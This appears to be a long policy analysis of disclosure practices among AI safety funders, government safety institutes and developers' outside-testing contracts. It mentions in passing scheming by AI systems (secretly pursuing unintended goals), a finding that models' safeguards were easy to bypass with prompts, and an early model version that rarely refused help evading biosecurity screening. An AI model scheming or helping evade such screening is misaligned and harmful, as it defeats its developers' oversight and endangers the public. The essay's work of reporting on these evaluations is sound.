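Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field, reports 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, worth about $400 million, and forecasts about $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure excludes unpublished grants because the compilers did not know their total.

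Coefficient publishes more than the law would require of a public charity, and does so sooner, typically within a few months of making a grant. In 2025, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, its list *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gave each grant's title, recipient, subject, amount and date. One entry showed $37,000 for SecureBio to improve its AI benchmarks. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models, so the entry shows one source of an evaluator's income. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, keeps its own list, *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, which includes $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland in October 2024 for a cybersecurity benchmark.

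Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that its databases contain "the vast majority of grants". It makes rare exceptions where publication could endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work "significantly less effective". An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, gave examples of grantees who lived in countries whose governments had targeted people running charitable projects, and of grantees who worked on contentious political issues and whose opponents could have used the information to prepare against them.

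Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) uses the phrase "many grants", which is weaker than "the vast majority", though this is probably just cautious legal drafting. Coefficient gives no number for either phrase, so a reader can't tell whether "the vast majority" means 99% of the money or 80%.

Published entries can also leave out important details. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages, though it kept the amounts and subject areas. It also groups similar grants together. The largest gap this leaves is in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, an April 2022 entry for $14,459,002. The entry names 24 researchers, most of them at universities, but doesn't list the amount each received. The average would be about $600,000, but the actual grants may have varied widely, and the phrase "recipients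 include" means there may have been others. One of the 24, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received support through a separate grant, which Open Philanthropy listed as $562,128 over two years.

Coefficient wrote a short summary of the work behind most of its grants from 2012 until mid-2025. It has since stopped, even though its spending on AI safety is growing. The summaries were limited as evidence because Coefficient's communications team drafted them and the grantee sometimes suggested changes, but they described what the money was for in more detail than a grant's title can.

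### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects, went further in explaining its decisions. Its report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million and explains some of them at length. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of Alexander Turner's research but thought the work was good enough to recommend a $220,000 grant to Turner. Another manager, Caleb Parikh, approved money for a workshop run by the AI company Conjecture and published his concerns about the company alongside the grant.

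In the report, Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, also disclosed that she worked for Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. She said the fund was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy.

The LTFF let grantees ask for privacy, and 52 of them did. They received $1.41 million in total, roughly 12% of the money paid out, or an average of only about $27,000 each. The fund did not name them, but it published their number and the total, so readers knew how much money went to unnamed grantees. Coefficient could publish the same two figures without exposing anyone, except perhaps in a year with very few private grants.

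Detailed explanations take time to write, and by 2026, according to the *Bulletin*, the LTFF had not published a payout report for a long time. That year EA Funds, the programme that ran it, announced that the LTFF would close and that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its work. The new fund promises to be "transparent by default", with a public database and, at first, quarterly reports. If the fund and a grantee conclude that the work should stay private, the fund will leave the grant out of the database but count it in the totals.

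The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. According to the *Bulletin*, it made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. SFF announces its grants in rounds, naming the organisations and amounts. A panel of recommenders judges the applications. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, says they had too little time to seriously investigate every promising applicant and relied heavily on rules of thumb. An SFF grant therefore does not necessarily mean that the recipient was thoroughly reviewed.

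Mowshowitz also reports that his blog depends on "generous, essentially unconditional, anonymous support". He says the donors never try to influence his decisions. That may well be true, but readers cannot check whether the donors have ties to the organisations he recommends.

Less is known about the total spending of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which has several donors. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps. AISTOF had not reported how much it had given out, so the *Bulletin* based its estimate that the fund gave about $10 million in 2025 on the $30 million it had raised over three years. Fast grantmaking can still be transparent, as it is at Manifund, a platform that can also pay grants within days but makes everything public. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025.

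### Developers' grants

The AI Safety Fund is the main shared grant programme of the large developers. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, support the fund alongside philanthropic donors, whom the Forum names as Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum doesn't say how much each donor gave, so readers can't tell whether most of the money came from industry.

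The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients and their project titles. Together they received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each, but the announcement doesn't give individual amounts. The Forum reports that it chose them from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process". It identifies the broad subject areas but not the reviewers or how they scored the proposals.

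The missing amounts matter because some recipients also test the donors' models. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Both organisations have worked with OpenAI. Without the amounts, readers can't tell how much either evaluator depends on the fund.

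The fund's management has also become less independent of its corporate donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced it was closing. The Forum, the developers' own association, then took over directly. The second round had opened in late 2024, so at least part of it took place under Meridian. In any future round, the Forum will oversee grants to organisations that may evaluate its members. The Forum explains the change, but neither of its two accounts describes a safeguard to keep member companies from influencing the choice of recipients.

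OpenAI has also run its own grant programmes, and their disclosures vary. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. It published the criteria in advance and later named the ten teams, so readers could see who got the money and how much. At the end of that year it announced a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Those grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, so readers who know only a recipient's name can't tell much about the size of its grant.

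The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon matter more than either programme. The *Bulletin* lists no AI safety grants from it in 2025 but estimates $250 million for 2026. This rough estimate draws on the foundation's announcements that it has given $130 million so far and plans to give $1 billion across all its causes.

In 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for money to build tests of dangerous capabilities. The call for proposals described the risks Anthropic wanted to measure and the features of a good test, so applicants knew the selection criteria. Anthropic also offers outside safety researchers free API credits for using its models, and it supports the Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI.

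Tax records rarely fill the gaps in what developers publish. Companies don't file Form 990, the annual return for nonprofits, and a public charity can leave a corporate donor's name out of the public copy of its return. Testing fees don't belong on Schedule B, the form's list of contributors, because they aren't contributions. Free credits may not appear there either, because the schedule covers gifts of money and property, and the IRS generally doesn't count donated services. Disclosing such help is therefore usually voluntary, as with the free tokens METR received.

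The published information about the main programmes compares as follows:

| Programme | Recipients named? | Individual amounts? | Reasons for selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Most organisations, but few individuals | Usually, except in some grouped entries | Short summaries of the work until mid-2025 |
| LTFF, 2022–23 | All but 52 grantees | Yes | Detailed for some grants |
| SFF | Yes | Yes | General account of the process |
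| AI Safety Fund, second round | Yes | No, only a total | Subject areas and a brief description of the review |
| OpenAI's ten public-input grants | Yes | Yes, $100,000 each | Criteria published in advance |

### How regranting hides the final recipient

Regranting is a practical way to fund small projects. EA Funds points out that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a new project happens, but many large institutions don't make grants that small. A small fund can review hundreds of such applications. US tax rules may also encourage a private foundation to let a public charity choose the recipients, because the foundation's grant can face extra restrictions if the foundation keeps the power to pick certain recipients.

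Each transfer can make the money harder to follow. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave money to the LTFF, which pooled it with other donations and made many small grants. To find the final recipients, a reader had to go from Open Philanthropy's records to the LTFF's, which left 52 of them unnamed. If those private grants drew on each donor's money in proportion to its share of the fund, roughly $600,000 of Open Philanthropy's money went to people the LTFF did not identify. Outsiders cannot tell which donor's money went to which person, and once the money is pooled, there may be no definite answer.

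The legal recipient may also have a different name from the project. In 2023, the LTFF was part of EA Funds, which operated under the Effective Ventures charities, so a donation to the LTFF was legally a donation to one of those charities. A tax return that named only Effective Ventures would have been correct but would not have shown which project the money was for.

When money passes through several layers of grantmakers, the field can also look better funded, or its funders more varied, than it is. The *Bulletin* warns that its totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, or when AISTOF pays grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, received its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others. An evaluator that listed Lightcone Commons, the LTFF and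 Coefficient as supporters might appear to have three independent sources of income, even though much of the money could have come from Moskovitz.

Funders can, in some cases, easily show who ultimately receives money given through an intermediary. Good Ventures lists a $30,000 grant titled "Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group", which names both the organisation that received the money and the research group it was for. When the intermediary chooses recipients later, the original funder can link to the intermediary's published list, if there is one.

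### Public First Action's donors

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards and gives money to three super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising. They must name their donors, but when a 501(c)(4) group gives them money, they name the group rather than the people who funded it. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for keeping the people behind at least $5.5 million anonymous in this way.

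The figure is a deduction. The group's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million on condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. If the group respected that condition, the $5.5 million it passed to the super PACs must have come from someone else. The total from undisclosed donors could be higher, since some of them may have paid for the group's other work.

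Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, which is its general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was promoting the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to the network, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". Five other people had given directly to the super PACs under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

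Cohen is right that the practice is common in Washington. Public First Action's main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, did not use it and named all its donors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that, according to Transformer, almost certainly has undisclosed donors of its own.

Transformer found it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies would hide its own donors. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because disclosure by AI companies is meant to reveal dangers in their products, while disclosure in politics is meant to prevent corruption. A more practical concern is that a law that burdens one AI company may help its rivals, and voters who see the advertisements cannot tell whether the anonymous donors own shares in a company that would benefit. The group's tax return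 should eventually show the size of each large gift but not who gave it, so the public may learn whether the money came from a few people or many.

### Tarbell and the newsrooms

Transformer is a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also pays reporters while they work at established news outlets. Tarbell's donors have included Open Philanthropy, which funds many of the organisations that Transformer and these reporters may write about. Critics have therefore asked whether the news outlets told readers who was paying for the reporters' work.

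Tarbell responds that its donors have no say over the journalism, and it names major funders on its website. Editors at the host outlets also decide what the reporters publish. If these arrangements work as described, they limit the donors' control, but someone reading a particular article still isn't told that the tie exists. Few people will look up a reporter's fellowship and then its funders. A sentence at the end of the article would be enough, ideally naming any donor with a direct interest in the story.

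Transformer's criticism of Public First Action is evidence of some independence, because it embarrassed a group whose side of the debate Tarbell's safety-minded donors would be expected to favour.

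## What do governments and their safety institutes publish?

Governments fund AI safety research and test models, so they have two sets of relationships to disclose. They are also subject to disclosure rules that private donors aren't. British departments publish their larger payments, US agencies list most grants and contracts on the public site USAspending.gov, and both countries have freedom of information laws that let people request government records. From these rules, the public learns much more about grants than about testing.

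### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, along with new donations that took the total to £27 million.

The money comes from a coalition of governments, charities, investors and companies. Its public members include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). UK AISI relies on OpenAI and Anthropic to help pay for one of its main programmes while also testing their models. This conflict of interest is less serious because the donations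 support outside researchers rather than UK AISI's own testers. But OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average award of £450,000.

UK AISI specified only OpenAI's contribution in the February announcement, so readers can't work out how much developers gave in total. The list of donors also includes Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant and may or may not have added its own money.

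UK AISI links to a full list of recipients and describes three of the projects. In one, the nonprofit LawZero is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. The descriptions explain the research well but don't give each grant's size or donor. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the average is a poor guide to the size of any one award.

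Government spending records fill only part of this gap. UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), publishes payments above £25,000. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, so DSIT would list the payments of about £42,000 from a £1 million grant over two years, but not the payments of about £8,000 from a £50,000 grant over six months. Some money may not pass through DSIT, because other members of the coalition can also fund projects.

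UK AISI is more open about the general terms in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Recipients own the intellectual property they create but must give the project a free licence to use it. Companies may receive an equity investment instead of a grant. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve publications, UK AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. A reader of a paper from the programme would therefore need to know which donor paid for it, and on what terms, to judge whether the researchers were free to publish everything.

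#### Who chose the projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the rules for the project's first round. Applications had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and the team had to be capable of doing the work. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped improve the proposal. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals so that sponsors wouldn't judge projects they had helped to write, and a selection board made the final decisions.

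The panel was independent of the research sponsors, but not necessarily of the donors. Under the rules, each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (the £5.6 million above) does not "influence the existing process" and only allows more already vetted projects to receive money. The dates support this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. But the assurance doesn't cover the other developers. Anthropic and AWS joined the coalition before the first applications came in, and UK AISI doesn't say in its announcement of the awards whether either company scored any applications.

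Some of the programme's advisers also have ties to AI companies or funding recipients. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists seven advisers, including Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. It identifies Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University but doesn't mention that he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, one of the recipients. The advisers guide the programme's research focus, and there is no public evidence that Kolter or Bengio influenced an award. UK AISI also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment. It could strengthen that assurance by publishing who declared a conflict and which decisions they stayed out of.

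In February 2026, both UK AISI and the government promised that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and written on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but still expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's *Grants* lists earlier schemes, including 20 grants for research on AI's risks to society and infrastructure, and a Challenge Fund that offered up to £200,000 per project.

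### ARIA's exemption

ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's donors, is exempt from the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which normally requires most public bodies to answer a request for information within 20 working days. The government that created ARIA wanted a small agency that could take risks without much bureaucracy, and argued that handling requests would take up too much staff time. People can still ask ARIA for environmental information, after the news organisation Democracy for Sale won a legal challenge. They can also ask DSIT, which is not exempt, for any records it holds about ARIA.

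In 2026 Democracy for Sale and the Guardian examined where ARIA's money had gone. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, report that ARIA allocated £400 million in two years, £52 million (13%) of it to 12 companies. Nine were based in the US, and the other three had American headquarters and set up British subsidiaries shortly before winning their awards. The venture capital firm Pillar VC, for example, incorporated its subsidiary a day before it received £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers. Rain Neuromorphics, a company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, received almost £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI. The journalists could not establish whether it was still trading.

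ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. It said it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific skills to Britain, under contracts that protect the benefits. Some recipients supported this account. Normal Computing, for example, said that ARIA had required it to build a British operation, and that it had reinvested about 150% of its award in the UK. The investigation shows that American companies received a significant share of the money, but it does not show that Britain got poor value. Most of the awards it describes had little to do with AI safety.

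The journalists found the recipients and amounts in ARIA's own published records, so the exemption had not hidden them. Amin and Wichers understood that ARIA's terms include a royalty when a company commercialises its research abroad, but they could not tell how this works in practice. At an ordinary public body, they could have requested the contracts and appealed against a refusal.

### NIST and the planned awards

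A 2023 dispute in the United States concerned disclosure before any funding had been paid. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. On 14 December, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director with several colleagues. They had learned that NIST planned to fund outside research for the institute but had not publicly announced a competition or explained how it would choose the recipients.

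In the letter, the committee's leaders also questioned the quality of AI safety research, arguing that researchers often cited one another, received too little criticism from outside experts, and disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold this research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work.

Politico reported that RAND, a large research organisation, was one of the intended recipients. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work that included AI. A federal award might therefore have gone, without open competition, to a group that the field's largest private funder already supported. NIST said it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process. There is no obvious public sign that it later funded RAND for this work.

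USAspending.gov would have shown such a grant only after NIST had made it. Publishing the call for applications and the criteria in advance, as UK AISI did for the Alignment Project, lets other organisations compete and critics object before a grant is made.

### Testing agreements with developers

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These short, non-binding statements of intent cover security research with UK AISI as well as subjects such as public services and investment. They confirm that a relationship exists and describe its general purpose, but they are not detailed testing contracts.

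The US government has published less. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The press release described the agreements but did not include their text. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It kept the voluntary agreements with companies, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

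In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. White House officials gave instructions for the removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal did not necessarily end the testing agreements, and CAISI continued to test models.

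For both institutes, the terms that would most help a reader appear to be private:

- how many days the testers get with a model before release
- which version they receive, and with which safeguards switched off
- whether the developer can review or redact the report
- whether the institute can publish a finding that the developer dislikes

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That is slightly longer than AEF-1's 20 working days, but submission is voluntary, and "up to" allows for a much shorter period.

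The terms of a testing arrangement can limit what the government learns. Under an earlier arrangement, announced in early 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to developers, would design new evaluations with the US institute. Developers could take the tests at Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This made testing cheaper for the government and available to small companies, but developers could keep worrying results private. If ten companies took a test and only the seven with good results shared them, the institute would see a 100% success rate when the true rate was 70%. Scale also gained a large conflict of interest that June, when Meta bought 49% of the company.

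#### When institutes name the models

Safety institutes have sometimes published detailed results about named models and sometimes hidden the names.

| Publication | Models tested | Named? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, May 2024 | Five models already available to the public | No, only as colours such as "Red" and "Purple" |
| UK and US institutes, November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Yes |
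| UK and US institutes, December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, before release | Yes |
| US centre, September 2025 | Three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compared with four American models | Yes |

In its May 2024 report, UK AISI found that the safeguards of all five models were easy to bypass with prompts. This was a useful warning about the industry, but the report identified the models only by colour, so customers couldn't use it to choose a safer product and no developer had to answer for its own result. Anyone could already use these models, so protecting access to unreleased models is not an obvious reason for withholding their names. UK AISI may still have wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, because it had no legal power to test their models without their cooperation.

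The two joint reports in 2024 show that an institute can name an unreleased model it has tested when the developer cooperates. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so the US centre could run the models itself and did not risk losing future access by criticising them. The centre's report strongly criticised the models' security. That criticism may well have been accurate, but a government that publishes findings about foreign rivals more readily than findings about domestic companies will give readers a skewed picture of the field.

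Developers publish some government findings in their system cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Neither card lists any from the US centre. The US centre may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out.

### What freedom of information laws can reach

UK AISI is part of DSIT, so people can request its records. The department can refuse if an exemption applies, and four are especially relevant to model testing:

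- **Section 41** protects information that someone gave the government in confidence, if releasing it would be a breach they could sue over.
- **Section 43** protects trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests.
- **Section 24** protects national security.
- **Section 23** protects information that comes from, or relates to, the security services, including the intelligence agency GCHQ.

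Under sections 24 and 43, officials must usually weigh the public interest in releasing the information against the reasons for withholding it. Sections 23 and 41 don't require this weighing, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence. Section 23 could matter a good deal because UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

A testing agreement should be easier to obtain than the test data. British tribunals have generally held that a contract is something both sides negotiated, rather than information one side gave the other in confidence, so section 41 usually doesn't cover its terms. DSIT could still argue that releasing them would harm the developer commercially.

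The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works in a similar way. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company. In 2019, the Supreme Court broadened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* by dropping the requirement to prove substantial competitive harm. Information now generally qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Other exemptions cover classified material and officials' internal deliberations. An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

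#### The request for the US testing framework

The June executive order told officials to write a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. By early August the White House had reportedly finished it, but had not said what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as MeriTalk noted. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain of a "black-box" process for limiting access to models and ask for an unclassified explanation within 30 days. By then the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

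The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August. It also asked for the participants' identities and contractual arrangements, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. At the start of September, the nonprofit sued two White House offices, the Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make them process the request quickly.

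The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices, declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The agency made that decision itself, and FOIA lets a requester ask a judge to review what an agency has withheld.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. A secret framework would make such favouritism hard to detect. There are good reasons to keep some material private. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass the test, and descriptions of a model's hacking methods could help criminals.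 Those reasons apply much less to the list of participating companies or the general rules for taking part.

### The US centre stops publishing

In June 2026, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted security to play a larger role in testing. The report relied on unnamed sources, but White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not dispute it in the statement the paper printed. She said that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI agenda together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

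OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. This could be a sign that the centre was doing competent work, that OpenAI preferred an evaluator it knew over the security agencies, or both.

The halt lasted well beyond the summer. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It had lost one director in April within days of his appointment, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. If the halt was meant to last only until officials had written the testing framework, that reason apparently no longer applied by August.

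The Associated Press also reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to protect current staff. This claim is less well established than the halt in publication. Outsiders would also have little to check, because an informal arrangement would not change the centre's formal place in the Commerce Department.

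Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but it would be very hard to spot without published reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

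CAISI received $10 million in 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times that figure, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it should be closer to $100 million. More money would pay for more testing, but it wouldn't by itself bring back the public reports, because the centre stopped issuing them on instructions from its superiors.

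The White House did not answer Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. Members of Congress had been asking about the halt for months. Associated Press dates their questions to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

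The informal reporting could also affect what the public can get through FOIA. The law covers CAISSI as part of the Commerce Department, but it does not cover the president's closest advisers or White House units that exist only to advise him. The public could still request CAISSI's own copies of its reports, subject to the usual exemptions. But if a White House adviser asked for changes by phone and kept the only notes, a requester might never learn about the call.

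## What do developers reveal about the outside testing of their models?

The US centre publishes nothing, so readers depend mainly on developers and private evaluators to learn what outside tests of American models found. The developer chooses the evaluators, supplies the model and publishes the system card, so it controls much of what readers see. How much an evaluator can add depends largely on its contract.

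### An ordinary test before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of testing work the company asks outsiders to do. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to measure a particular ability, such as hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods and results without rerunning the tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

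OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had trained a version to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that a criminal could do with the model. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise it instead. The review lasted several weeks and led to changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

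The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, uses broader categories in its report on third-party assessments. It includes "supplementation", in which outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own testing rather than check its claims. It also allows a developer's own staff to carry out an "open-ended assessment" if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Both can be useful, but most readers would not expect either to be called third-party assessment.

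The evaluator then signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access to the model. The Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need. OpenAI gives them access by default to models it intends to release. It gives more access when a test requires it, for example by switching off safeguards.

OpenAI gave more detail in July 2025, when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The longest continuous access any evaluator had to its o3 model before release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators had a higher limit on requests than ordinary customers. They could also ask OpenAI not to store their questions and the model's answers, though this was not always technically possible. A developer that stores an evaluator's questions could use them to prepare its next model.

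SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow one test almost day by day:

- **26 October 2026:** SecureBio gets access to the model.
- **30 October:** It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplies updated versions.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivers its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI releases the model.
- **2 December:** SecureBio publishes a summary with a link to the full report.

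SecureBio thus had 15 weekdays between first access and final report, more than the four it got for GPT-6 Astra but fewer than AEF-1's 20. It also had only a week with the updated versions, which were closest to the product customers would use.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters around them. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had published results only for the final version, readers would not have learned that the weakness existed or that an outside test had led OpenAI to fix it.

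### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Critics and defenders of AI developers can use them to debate specific contract language rather than general promises of transparency.

One excerpt allows the evaluator to use its work for research, teaching and academic papers, but not commercially. The evaluator must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and it must get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing anything.

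The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, everything those models produce, and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. An evaluator's own test scores are therefore confidential if they come from an unreleased model.

Waiting for the launch solves only part of this problem. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, but the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious weakness in an October version, and the developer releases a corrected version in November. On a plain reading, the October results are still confidential in December because the public never got the October version. Even results from the released version need written approval if the evaluator produced them under the contract. SecureBio's main finding concerned an early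 version of this kind, so OpenAI presumably either approved publication of the finding or had agreed to different terms.

Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. An evaluator under this clause could not freely tell readers that OpenAI had a right to approve its report. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath similarly stopped it from naming OpenAI as the funder. OpenAI loosened this restriction slightly by publishing the excerpts, because the clause doesn't cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. Evaluators can now cite the published wording, though they may still need permission to confirm that it appears in their own contracts.

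The remaining excerpt is more permissive and seems to come from a different agreement. Most information stops being confidential after two years, with an exception for trade secrets. Researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They can also disclose what a law or court requires if they make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so readers cannot tell which terms apply to which evaluators.

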